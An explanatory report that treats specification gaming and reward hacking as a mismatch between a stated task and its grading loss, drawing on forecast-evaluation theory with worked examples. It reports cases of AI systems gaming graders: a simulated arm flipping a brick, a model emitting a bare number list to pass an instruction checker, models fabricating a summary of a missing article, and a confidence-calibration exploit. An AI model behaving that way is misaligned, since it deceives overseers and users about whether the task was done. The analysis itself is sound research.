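# Specification gaming as a mismatch between the stated task and the grading loss

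## What does it mean for an instruction and its grader to disagree?

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system scores well on its designers' chosen measure of success but fails at the task they had in mind. It is also commonly called reward hacking, though some researchers reserve that term for behaviour that arises during training. The problem is most familiar from reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method used to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The system tries many actions, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The grader is only a stand-in for the designers' goal. It may be a formula, a program that checks answers, a human rater or a second language model (an *LLM judge*), which often marks against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria.

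Forecasters met a version of this problem decades ago. Someone asks for a number, such as next year's inflation, and later scores the answer against what happened. Statisticians showed that the number that scores best can differ from the number requested, and they can often calculate what it is. The AI literature on gaming consists largely of striking cases. Forecasting theory gives a precise sense in which an instruction and its grader can disagree, so we can ask how many of those cases fit it.

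### The Lego block

The standard example of such a disagreement comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017), in which researchers tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for progress, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for completing the stack. They counted the brick as grasped when it was 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that it must then be in the hand.

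While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues at one point calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made the case famous. It describes a reward based on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down, even if the arm doesn't lift it. Popov and colleagues also mention a less famous failure, in which the arm did not stack the bricks because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The arm was capable of the task, since their final controllers stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

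Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, had gathered about 60 such examples. They defined specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They blamed the specification because, in their view, the learning algorithm had worked correctly by finding behaviour that earns reward.

### A belief about a repair

An instruction and its grader can also disagree in forecasting. Suppose an answerer believes a repair will take 1 day with probability 0.40, 2 days with probability 0.25 and 10 days with probability 0.35. These probabilities are the answerer's *predictive distribution*, written $F$.

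A request for a single number forces the answerer to compress $F$, and there are several ways to do it. The mode, or likeliest value, is 1 day. The median, the point at which the accumulated probability passes one half, is 2 days. The mean is $0.40 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.35 \times 10 = 4.4$ days. Statisticians call any such rule for reducing a distribution to one value a *functional*:

$$F \mapsto T(F)$$

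The grader has a rule of its own. A *scoring function*, or grading loss, takes the answer $x$ and the true outcome $y$ and returns a penalty, so that lower is better:

$$S(x, y) \geq 0$$

A grader that marks exact matches, for example, gives a penalty of 0 when $x = y$ and 1 otherwise. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, the answerer can only compare average penalties, weighting each possible outcome $Y$ by its probability under $F$. The *best-scoring answer*, which decision theorists call the Bayes act, has the lowest average:

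$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \mathbb{E}_F[S(x, Y)]$$

Now suppose the instruction is "report the expected time", with "expected" in its mathematical sense, and the grader accepts only exact matches. The correct answer is the mean, 4.4 days. But the belief gives no probability to a repair taking 4.4 days, so that answer fails every time. The best-scoring answer is 1, which succeeds with probability 0.40, compared with 0.35 for 10 and 0.25 for 2.

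The person who replies "1" has the same belief about the repair as before and is accurately reporting its mode, although nobody asked for the mode. They have not lied or found a loophole. The error may still harm whoever relies on the answer. A customer who reads the 1 as an average and plans accordingly will underestimate the average by more than three days.

The condition that rules out such conflicts is *consistency*. A scoring function is consistent for a functional $T$ when following the stated task always gives the best expected score, whatever the answerer believes:

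$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(T(F), Y)] \leq \mathbb{E}_F[S(x, Y)] \quad \text{for every } F \text{ and every } x$$

Exact matching fails this test for the mean, since under the repair belief the answer 4.4 has an expected penalty of 1, while the answer 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.60. Squared error, $(x-y)^2$, passes the test. The mean now has an expected penalty of 17.04 and the mode 28.6, so the person who follows the instruction does better. A functional is *elicitable* if some scoring function makes it the unique best-scoring answer. These definitions follow Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2010), which also works out which scoring functions suit which functionals.

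When a task asks for a probability, a *proper scoring rule* gives answerers the best expected score for reporting the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The phrase "whatever the answerer believes" matters in the definition because a mismatch between instruction and grader can go unnoticed for a long time. If the answerer were certain that the repair would take 2 days, the mean, median and mode would all be 2, and exact matching would reward the right reply. Checking a grader only on questions the answerer is certain about would never expose the mismatch.

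### The "directive" and the word "best"

The vocabulary comes from weather forecasting. In a 1985 passage that Gneiting quotes, Murphy and Daan assumed that forecasters receive a "directive" about how to arrive at their forecasts, and argued that the evaluation measure should be consistent with it. If the directive is to "forecast the expected (or mean) value of the variable", they wrote, mean squared error is an appropriate measure because forecasting the mean minimises it. The directive is the *stated task*, which is what the instruction asks the answerer to report.

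Many requests contain no directive at all. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, pointed out that economic forecasters are asked only to "predict" an outcome or give their "best prediction", with no definition of "best". Users sometimes assume the forecasts are means, but the mean is the best answer only under squared error and a family of related losses. Other losses favour the median, the mode or some other point of the distribution. Two mechanics with the same belief about the repair could answer "1" and "4.4" because they reported different points of the distribution, and a customer would think they disagreed about the car.

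A request can go wrong in two ways. Murphy and Daan were concerned about a clear directive paired with an unsuitable score. Engelberg and colleagues described an unclear directive, which leaves forecasters to guess what kind of answer counts as good. Anyone who grades those forecasts is deciding what "best" means after the forecasters have answered, and some honest forecasters will lose points because they guessed differently.

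### Intention, instruction and grader

The answer the requester wants, the answer the instruction specifies and the answer the grader rewards can all differ. Suppose the customer with the broken car wants to know how long to hire a replacement so as not to be left without a car. The useful answer is then 10 days. An instruction to report the expected time would not produce that answer, and grading by squared error would not correct the problem, because it is consistent with the instruction.

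*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) centres its account of deployed AI agents on this first gap. It describes a user's prompt as a lossy projection of a latent intent, which also includes constraints the user took for granted and alternatives they rejected without writing them down. An agent can satisfy the prompt literally but violate the intent. The paper also counts this as reward hacking, treating the prompt as the faulty reward. In this report's terms, however, it is a gap between intention and instruction, which can exist without a separate grader.

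In the Lego case, the arm received only a reward and no instruction in words, so the failure was a mismatch between what the researchers intended and what their formula rewarded. Language models usually have both an instruction and a grader, often written by different people. A model can therefore receive a perfectly clear request and still score higher by doing something else.

This second gap can be wide. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from IFBench, a benchmark that adds a program-checkable constraint to an ordinary request. Without the constraint, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well, and three LLM judges gave its reply an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the reply also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges' average fell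 to 2.00, but the checking program gave full credit because it tests only the constraint.

That instruction clearly stated a request and a constraint, but the grader covered only one of them. A single reply cannot show that the score caused the behaviour, since the model may simply have handled an awkward demand badly. The training experiments are better evidence. When Yoon and colleagues trained models on the checking program's verdicts, the models moved towards what the grader rewarded and away from the rest of the instruction. Average constraint satisfaction across five model configurations rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while answer quality, as rated by another language model, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

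When the grader is a written rubric, its wording can also differ from what its author meant. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for replies that satisfy the literal wording of a rubric but violate its intended meaning. In such a case, the rubric's author may have understood the instruction perfectly but failed to write that understanding down.

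The claim to test is therefore that *some* reward hacking is a gap between the instruction and the grader, meaning that the best-scoring answer differs from the one the instruction requests. If so, one could predict such behaviour from the grading rule before training any model, and would not need to assume that the model intends to deceive.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Every model tested did this in most of the paper's eight settings. In one setting, the model must complete a set of tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. The prompt discloses that the grader checks loosely for an answer in the right format, and some models invent a summary of an article that does not exist. As in the repair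 example, the reply that scores best is not the one the task calls for. The conduct is much worse here, because the invented summary is false and the reply "1" was not. A theory of scores can explain why fabrication is rewarded, but not why one model fabricates and another reports the missing file.

Other cases are harder to reconcile with the claim. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that "reward misspecification" would be a better name for the whole phenomenon, but it also observes that a right-or-wrong checker treats an honestly derived answer and one taken from a stolen answer key as the same. With a stolen key, the instruction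 and the grader may agree completely about which answer is correct. The grader doesn't check how the system got the answer, and a scoring function of the form $S(x, y)$ has no input for that.

### Earlier statements of the link

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) is the clearest early work connecting forecast scoring with reward hacking. It likens some incentive problems on forecasting websites to the specification gaming examples that Krakovna and colleagues had collected. Its main example is the scoring formula of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that asks for probabilities and averages a version of the Brier score over the life of a question. If an event happens early, the question closes early, and the first few forecasts make up the whole average.

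Sempere and Lawsen consider a question with a 10 per cent chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and a 90 per cent chance of resolving "no" after a year. The first two weeks determine the whole score if the question resolves "yes", but only 2/52 of it if the question resolves "no". A forecaster who believes 10 per cent therefore gets the best expected score by stating about 74 per cent for those two weeks. The answer the task asks for and the best-scoring answer differ by 64 percentage points, which anyone with the scoring formula can calculate.

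They doubt that forecasters do this on purpose, and argue that it can happen without intent. Forecasters whose habits happen to suit the formula rise in the rankings, and others adjust in response to their scores. Reinforcement learning shapes a model in much the same way.

A second explicit link comes from work on language models that state how confident they are in their answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a "non-hackable" reward partly by the proper-scoring condition, but also require that models not sacrifice correct answers for honest confidence. The Brier score alone fails the second requirement. A model that has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and says so, has an expected penalty of 0.21. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer and states a confidence near zero, its penalty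 is near zero. The scoring rule is proper, but the instruction was to answer correctly *and* state an honest confidence, and the grader rewards only the honest confidence. IFBench has the same kind of defect.

Both works deal with stated probabilities. Extending the idea to means and medians, and then to code tests and rubrics, is an inference with one obvious difficulty. In the repair example, the disagreement disappears once the answerer knows how long the repair will take, but the robot arm would still have scored better by flipping the brick even with perfect knowledge of the outcome. Gneiting's general framework covers both cases because it allows any action and any loss, and the best-scoring action is the one with the lowest expected loss. The more precise results, which identify the number that a given score leads an uncertain forecaster to report, apply to the narrower setting where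 the answer is a forecast and the grader compares it with an outcome.

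## Which answer does each scoring function reward?

A few lines of algebra give the best-scoring answer for each of the most common scoring functions. The repair belief (1 day with probability 0.40, 2 days with 0.25 and 10 days with 0.35) is lopsided enough that these answers differ.

### Squared error and absolute error

Write $\mu$ for the mean of the belief. Expanding the square around $\mu$ splits the expected squared error into two parts:

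$$\mathbb{E}_F[(x-Y)^2] = (x-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_F(Y)$$

The variance measures the spread of the belief and does not depend on $x$. The other term is zero when $x = \mu$ and positive everywhere else, so only the mean gets the best score. For the repair belief, the variance is 17.04, which is the mean's score from earlier. An answer of 10 is 5.6 away from the mean, which adds $5.6^2 = 31.36$ for a total of 48.4.

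For absolute error, $|x-y|$, suppose the answerer raises $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Outcomes at or below $x$ become $\varepsilon$ further away, and outcomes above it become $\varepsilon$ closer. The expected penalty therefore changes by

$$\varepsilon\,[P(Y \le x) - P(Y > x)]$$

Raising the answer lowers the expected penalty as long as more than half the probability lies above it, so the best answer is the median. Moving from 1 day to 2 changes the expected penalty by $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$. Each day beyond 2 adds $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$, so 2 is the best answer. The length of the long delay doesn't affect this result. If it were 100 days instead of 10, the mean would rise from 4.4 to 35.9, but the median would still be 2.

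A lopsided version of absolute error rewards other points of the distribution. Suppose the penalty is $\alpha$ for each day the answer is too low and $1-\alpha$ for each day it is too high. By the same argument, the best answer is the point where the accumulated probability reaches $\alpha$, called the $\alpha$-quantile. This score suits a customer who is hiring a replacement car and doesn't want to be stranded. The accumulated probability at 2 days is 0.65, so 10 days becomes the best answer once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.65. This happens when a day without a car costs the customer more than about 1.9 times as much as a day of unneeded hire.

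### Exact matches and tolerances

Exact matching rewards the most likely outcome, as with the answer of 1 day, because it penalizes every mistake equally. *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (2017) shows that, for forecasts of categories and under its assumptions about penalties, the most likely category is always the best answer only if all errors carry the same penalty. If missing a disease carries a larger penalty than a false alarm, a doctor with a well-founded belief can score better by naming a less likely diagnosis.

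Exact matching can't rank answers about a continuous quantity such as temperature, because any single exact value has probability zero and so every answer has the same expected penalty. A grader can instead accept any answer within a tolerance $c$ of the truth. The best-scoring answer is then the midpoint of the interval of width $2c$ that contains the most probability. As the tolerance shrinks, this midpoint approaches the mode, but no score rewards the mode of a continuous quantity exactly.

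With a tolerance of one day, any answer from 1 to 2 days is close enough to both short repair times to be marked correct, so it fails with a probability of only 0.35. With a tolerance of 4.5 days, 5.5 is the only answer that can never be marked wrong, because it is exactly 4.5 days from both 1 and 10. Yet the answerer is certain that the repair will not take close to 5.5 days.

Tolerances can also be proportional. Gneiting discusses a proposal from medical statistics to count a predicted lifetime as accurate if the patient lives between half and twice that long. For example, a prediction of 2 months is right if the patient dies between 1 and 4 months later. The best-scoring prediction is again the midpoint of a most probable interval, but on a logarithmic scale.

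### Percentage error and relative error

Businesses often forecast quantities of very different sizes, such as the sales of many products, and want an error measure that accounts for size. Absolute percentage error divides the absolute difference between the forecast $x$ and the outcome $y$ by the outcome, $|x-y|/y$. Relative error, as Gneiting uses the term, divides it by the forecast, $|x-y|/x$. The two measures reward nearly opposite answers.

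The reason is that weighting a score has the same effect as changing the belief. If a grader multiplies a penalty $S(x,y)$ by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the expected penalty becomes

$$\sum_y w(y)\,f(y)\,S(x,y)$$

where $f(y)$ is the probability of outcome $y$. Only the product $w(y)f(y)$ matters. The best answer is therefore the one that the unweighted score would reward if the answerer's probabilities were proportional to $w(y)f(y)$.

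Percentage error is absolute error with weight $1/y$, so short repairs count for more. The effective probabilities of 1, 2 and 10 days become about 71, 22 and 6 per cent, and the median repair time is 1 day. Relative error is $y\,|1/x - 1/y|$, the absolute error between reciprocals with weight $y$. This makes the effective probabilities 9, 11 and 80 per cent, and the median is 10 days. Squaring the two errors brings the best answers closer together, to about 1.2 and 8.3 days.

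The table gives the expected penalty for four possible answers. The units differ between scores, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Scoring function | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 4.4 | Answer 10 | Best-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Correct within one day | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 | anything from 1 to 2 |
| Absolute percentage error | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.86 | 4.60 | 1 |
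| Absolute error | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.92 | 5.60 | 2 |
| Squared error | 28.60 | 22.80 | 17.04 | 48.40 | 4.4 |
| Relative error | 3.40 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 10 |

Each of the four answers is best under some score, and the largest is ten times the smallest. Someone who hears "10 days" can't tell whether the mechanic is pessimistic about the repair or is responding sensibly to relative error.

These gaps depend on the shape of the belief. Gneiting cites a 1969 theorem by the economist Clive Granger for beliefs that are symmetric with a single peak, so that the mean, median and mode coincide. Reporting that common value then gets the best expected result under any score that depends only on the size of the miss and is lowest when the miss is zero. Asking for the mean but grading by absolute error is therefore harmless for these beliefs, and the mismatch can go unnoticed until someone asks about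 a skewed quantity, such as a delay, a cost or a rainfall total. The theorem does not cover percentage error, because its penalty also depends on the size of the outcome.

### A pessimist who beats a statistician

Gneiting simulated a contest between forecasters to show how these differences affect the results. The forecasters predicted a volatile asset price one day ahead, 100,000 times. Each price was the square of a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance $\sigma^2$ that changed daily in response to earlier draws. The mean of such a square is $\sigma^2$, so anyone who knew the day's variance also knew the true mean of the price.

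The "statistician" knew the variance and always reported the true mean. The "optimist" said 5 every day and the "pessimist" said 0.05, although the price averages 1 in the long run. A later entrant, "Mr. Bayes", had the same information as the statistician and also knew which score the grader would use. Their average penalties were as follows.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
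|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Before Mr. Bayes joined, the statistician won only on squared error. The pessimist won on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist on relative error.

The absolute-error result comes from skewness. The price falls below its mean whenever the random draw lands within one standard deviation of zero, so the statistician, who forecasts the mean, is too high on about 68 per cent of days. The median is only $0.455\sigma^2$. The pessimist is usually too low by almost the whole price, but the price averages only 1, so the pessimist's average error is 0.96. The pessimist wins by a tiny margin that depends on the particular numbers in the simulation, but someone who ignores all the evidence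 should score much worse than someone who knows the true distribution.

Under percentage error, a few days with prices close to zero dominate the average. If the price is 0.00001, a forecast of 1 misses by about 100,000 times the price, and a smaller forecast is penalized proportionately less. Relative error divides by the forecast instead, so a high forecast reduces the penalty. Dividing the optimist's average miss of 4.35 by 5 gives 0.87, while dividing the pessimist's 0.96 by 0.05 gives about 19.

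Mr. Bayes adapts his forecast to each score: on a day when $\sigma^2 = 1$, he reports 1 for squared error, 0.455 for absolute error and 2.366 for relative error. He matches the statistician on squared error and beats everyone on the other scores. The statistician therefore lost by answering a different question from the one being scored, not through lack of knowledge. Gneiting concluded that forecasters need to know either the score or the summary they should report.

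However, knowing the scoring function does not guarantee a useful forecast. Under percentage error, a smaller positive forecast always has a better expected score, so no positive forecast is optimal. Mr. Bayes therefore reports 0.0000000001 every day. He wins by a huge margin, although his forecast uses none of his knowledge of the market and anybody could copy it. His excellent score for a worthless forecast is a close parallel to the case of the robot arm that flipped the Lego brick.

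The pessimist won without knowing how forecasts were scored or trying to exploit the scoring. A firm that kept whichever forecaster had the lowest absolute error would still keep the pessimist. The same could happen to a developer who chooses between trained models by their scores, even if none of the models has learned anything about the grader.

In three business surveys published between 1995 and 2007, 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used percentage error. Gneiting warned that it tends to favour severe underforecasts and urged organisations to reconsider using it. A retailer that chose its demand forecasts by percentage error would risk running out of stock.

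### Which scores fit the mean and which fit a quantile

Squared error is one of many scores that are consistent for the mean. The statistician Leonard Savage identified the rest in 1971. Under mild smoothness conditions, they are exactly the *Bregman functions*,

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x)$$

where $\phi$ is any convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. The formula measures how far the graph at $y$ lies above the tangent line drawn at $x$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t^2$ gives squared error.

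A short calculation shows why they all reward the mean. Compare the expected penalty for an answer $x$ with that for $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(x,Y)] - \mathbb{E}_F[S(\mu,Y)] = \phi(\mu) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(\mu - x)$$

The right-hand side is the gap between a convex curve and one of its tangents, which is never negative, so no answer does better than $\mu$. If $\phi$ is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, every other answer does worse.

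The Brier score belongs to the same family because it is squared error applied to an outcome of 1 or 0, whose mean is the event's probability. Analysts in finance use another member, QLIKE, to score volatility forecasts. It comes from $\phi(t) = -\log t$ and equals $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) explains that a score for means works here because a quantity's variance is the mean of its square when the quantity has a mean of zero, as analysts often assume.

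Scores in the family have the same best answer but can rank the others differently. Under the repair belief, QLIKE gives the mean of 4.4 days the lowest expected penalty, 0.50. The answer 10 comes next with 0.76, followed by 2 with 0.91 and 1 with 2.42. Squared error puts 10 last. Consistency therefore ensures that following the instruction exactly gets the lowest expected penalty, but it does not determine which of two imperfect answers is better. Grading usually compares imperfect answers, so the choice of score within the family still matters.

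For the $\alpha$-quantile, the consistent scores are the *generalized piecewise linear* functions, again under mild conditions:

$$S(x,y) = (\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\} - \alpha)\,(g(x) - g(y))$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ equals 1 when the answer is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is any function that never decreases. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $g(t) = t$, the scoring function is half the absolute error, which rewards the median. Replacing $g$ with a logarithm still rewards the median, because taking logarithms does not change which outcome is in the middle.

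Anyone with a grading formula can check whether it belongs to the family that matches the request. *Metrics and scoring*, in the user guide for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, tells users to choose the target summary first, then a strictly consistent score for it.

### When the score decides the question

People often choose a score for some other attractive property. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, for example, used to ask its forecasters for daily maximum temperatures without saying which summary it wanted or how it would score them. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes how a team at the bureau looked for a suitable score by considering which errors the public would forgive. The team preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. It also preferred a 9°C error followed by a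 perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C.

Absolute error fails the first test and squared error narrowly fails the second. The team chose *Huber loss*, which squares small errors but grows only linearly once the error passes a threshold, here 3°C. It passes both tests, but choosing it also determined which forecast scores best, and therefore which question forecasters are rewarded for answering. With a threshold of 3 days, the best-scoring answer to the repair question is exactly 3 days, between the median of 2 and the mean of 4.4. A forecaster asked for "the" repair time would not guess that answer.

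A more troubling case is the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), a score that meteorologists use to evaluate rainfall forecasts, including those from machine-learning models. A forecaster in a desert can be right nearly every day by always saying "dry". Meteorologists devised *equitable* scores to remove the advantage of such forecasts. Under these scores, every constant forecast has the same expected score when the weather follows the local climate. SEEPS is an equitable score that sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy categories, with boundaries and penalties that depend on the location.

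A scoring function must penalise missing rare rain much more than a false alarm if "always dry" is to score no better than "always heavy" in a dry place. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) works out how this affects a forecaster who wants a good score. Suppose the forecaster expects dry conditions with probability 0.4, light rain with 0.5 and heavy rain with 0.1. In a climate where 80 per cent of days are dry, the expected SEEPS penalties are 2.25 for forecasting dry, 1.00 for light and 0.73 for heavy. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is therefore heavy rain, the category the forecaster considers least likely. In a climate where 30 per cent of days are dry, the same belief makes "dry" the best forecast.

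Taggart and Loveday proved this more generally, for a broad class of equitable scores. The best single-number forecast lies at a *crossing point*, the amount of rain at which the forecaster's probability of getting that much or less overtakes the local climate's. Their example is a weather system crossing nine places, from very dry to very wet. The forecaster has the same belief at every place, with a 65 per cent chance of some rain, a 2.5 per cent chance of more than 10 mm, a mean of 2.9 mm and a median of 2.5 mm. Even so, the best forecast under two of the equitable scores is 11.6 mm in the driest place and 0 mm in the wettest.

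Defenders of equitable scores have argued that these scores discourage biased forecasts and make the spread of forecasts resemble that of the observed weather. Taggart and Loveday tested the second claim with normally distributed weather and perfectly calibrated forecasters. Forecasts of the mean varied less than the weather and crossing-point forecasts varied more, but the mean forecasts came closer to the observed spread in both cases they tried.

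Their results concern incentives, and they do not report a weather model that has learned to exaggerate in this way. They warn that a model can score better by shifting towards the rewarded behaviour as well as by providing better information. In their view, SEEPS would reward a model that captured the movement of weather systems well but produced too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones. That might be acceptable to someone who wants an alert to locally unusual rain, but it would badly mislead someone who reads the forecast as an amount of water.

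Asking for a full probability distribution does not necessarily solve the problem. Taggart and Loveday studied the diagonal score, an equitable score for whole distributions, and showed that it is proper, so an honest report always achieves the best expected score. But other reports can achieve it too. In their example, the local temperature averages 20°C with a standard deviation of 10°C, and the forecaster expects 28°C with a standard deviation of 4°C. Reports with standard deviations of 1, 2, 6 and 9°C can all match the honest report's expected score, so the forecaster can overstate their confidence without being penalized.

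### When the grader never sees the outcome

A river may not reach flood level during the seven days that a flood forecast covers. Statisticians call such a record *censored*, because it shows only that the event had not happened by the end of the forecast period. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) examines how censoring affects grading.

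In a simulation of the failure times of 10,000 products, two of the forecasters know everything about each product except the length of a final stage, which lasts one month on average. "HighInfoHannah" has the correct distribution for that stage, while "PessimisticPenny" believes it lasts half a month on average. Even when every failure time is available for scoring, Penny's mean forecasts have a lower absolute error than Hannah's (0.706 against 0.729). This is because the final stage is skewed, with a median of about 0.69 months, and Penny's mistaken mean of 0.5 happens to be closer to that median than Hannah's correct mean of 1. When both report medians instead, Hannah has the lower error (0.686 against 0.754).

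Censoring adds a problem that a proper score alone doesn't fix. Taggart and colleagues graded full probability distributions after four months, using only the 21 per cent of products that had already failed. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which is proper when the grader sees every outcome. Penny won again, by 0.237 to 0.315. Grading only the failed products overrepresented early failures, so the best-scoring answer shifted towards predicting early failure.

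The grader can fix this by keeping every case and treating any time beyond the deadline as "later than the deadline", in both the forecasts and the outcomes. With a six-month deadline, Hannah again has the better score, 0.232 to 0.275. The method also works for medians and other quantiles, but if the correct answer lies beyond the deadline, the grader can confirm only that the forecaster said "later".

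Taggart and colleagues proved that if a grader stops watching at a deadline, no score based on the resulting records can reliably reward the mean. Suppose the car's owner stops checking after five days. A repair that takes 10 days and one that takes 100 then leave the same record, "not finished". Changing the long delay in the repair belief from 10 days to 100 raises the mean sharply but doesn't change what the owner should expect to see.

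## Can every instruction be matched by a scoring function?

A deadline that hides late outcomes can make it impossible to reward reporting the mean. Some other instructions are impossible to reward even when the grader sees every outcome, such as "report the variance" or, for a continuous quantity, "report the most likely value". These functionals are not elicitable, which means that no scoring function gives the correct answer alone the best expected score for every belief.

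### Mixing two beliefs

Many proofs that a functional is not elicitable use a condition from Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two garages repairs a car, and the correct answer to some request is $t$ for either garage. Before the toss, the customer's belief is a mixture of the two garages' distributions, $F_0$ and $F_1$. If the functional is elicitable, the correct answer for the mixture must also be $t$.

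The proof is short. If the second garage gets the car with probability $p$, the expected penalty under the mixture $F_p$ is a weighted average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{F_p}[S(x,Y)] = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[S(x,Y)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{F_1}[S(x,Y)]$$

Both terms on the right are lowest at $x = t$ and nowhere else, so the same is true of their sum.

The mean passes this test, but the variance fails it:

1. A person who is certain that the outcome will be 0 has a variance of 0.
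2. A person who is certain that it will be 1 also has a variance of 0.
3. An even mixture of the two beliefs has a variance of $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$.

To reward the correct answer in the first two cases, a score must penalise "0" less than "¼" both when the outcome is 0 and when it is 1. But then "0" beats "¼" however a fair coin lands, so a forecaster who honestly reports uncertainty about the toss always scores worse than one who claims to have none. The same argument rules out a suitable score for any measure of spread that is zero for a certain belief and positive for the coin toss, such as the standard deviation.

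### The most likely value

The mode is a harder case because it passes the test. If two densities have their highest point in the same place, so does any mixture of them. Ingo Steinwart and colleagues proved in 2014 that passing the test is usually enough to make a functional elicitable. But their theorem applies only to functionals that change continuously with the belief, and the mode can jump. Exact matching rewards the mode of a discrete quantity, such as a repair time in whole days. For continuous quantities, Gneiting wrote in 2010 that he did not know whether the mode was elicitable.

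Claudio Heinrich settled the question in 2014 by proving that no score works for the mode across all continuous distributions. His proof used densities with a very tall spike that contains almost no probability, so a grader could collect many outcomes and never see one near the spike. Few real quantities look like this, which could have limited the result's practical importance, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that the mode is still not elicitable when every density is continuous and has only one peak.

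A nearly flat belief illustrates the idea behind Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler's proof. Suppose a repair could take any time up to 10 days, with almost equal probability. If the density has a faint bump at 3 days, the mode is 3, and if the bump is at 7 days, the mode is 7. As the bump shrinks, the two beliefs become almost identical but their modes stay four days apart. The expected penalty must be lower for answering 3 under one belief and for answering 7 under the other, so the two answers must have equal expected penalties under the flat belief. This holds for flat beliefs over every interval that contains both points. By comparing intervals, they showed that the penalty for almost every possible outcome must be the same whichever answer the forecaster gives, so the score cannot reward reporting the mode.

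Grading with a small tolerance still approximates the mode. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) calls the mode "asymptotically elicitable" for this reason, and builds tests of mode forecasts on the idea. But choosing the tolerance is difficult, as a simulation in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) illustrates. The simulated distribution has a narrow peak near −2 with about a quarter of the probability, and a broad hump around 2 with the rest. The narrow peak is about 3 per cent taller, so the mode is there. In each of 1,000 trials, Dearborn and Frongillo drew 10,000 outcomes and found the answer that was within the tolerance of the most outcomes.

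With a tolerance of 0.5, this answer was never closer to the true mode than to the other peak. An interval that wide captures about 19.6 per cent of the probability around 2 but 17.7 per cent around −2, so the wrong peak scores higher. With tolerances of 0.1 or less, the right peak scores higher in expectation, but the answer was closer to the true mode in only 424 to 447 of the 1,000 trials. At a tolerance of 0.001, even the best answer matches only about four outcomes in 10,000 on average, so which answer wins depends largely on chance. A narrow tolerance may therefore need far more data than the grader has.

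### Asking for two numbers

The variance becomes easy to reward if the forecaster also reports the mean. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, explain why. The mean of $Y$ and the mean of $Y^2$ are each elicitable, and together they determine the variance. A grader can therefore ask for the mean $m$ and the variance $v$, convert them into those two means, and apply squared error to each:

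$$S(m,v;y) = (m-y)^2 + (v+m^2-y^2)^2$$

Under the repair belief, the best-scoring pair is $m = 4.4$ and $v = 17.04$, as it should be. Certainty of 0 now has the answer (0, 0) and certainty of 1 has the answer (1, 0). Because these answers differ, the mixture condition no longer restricts the mixture.

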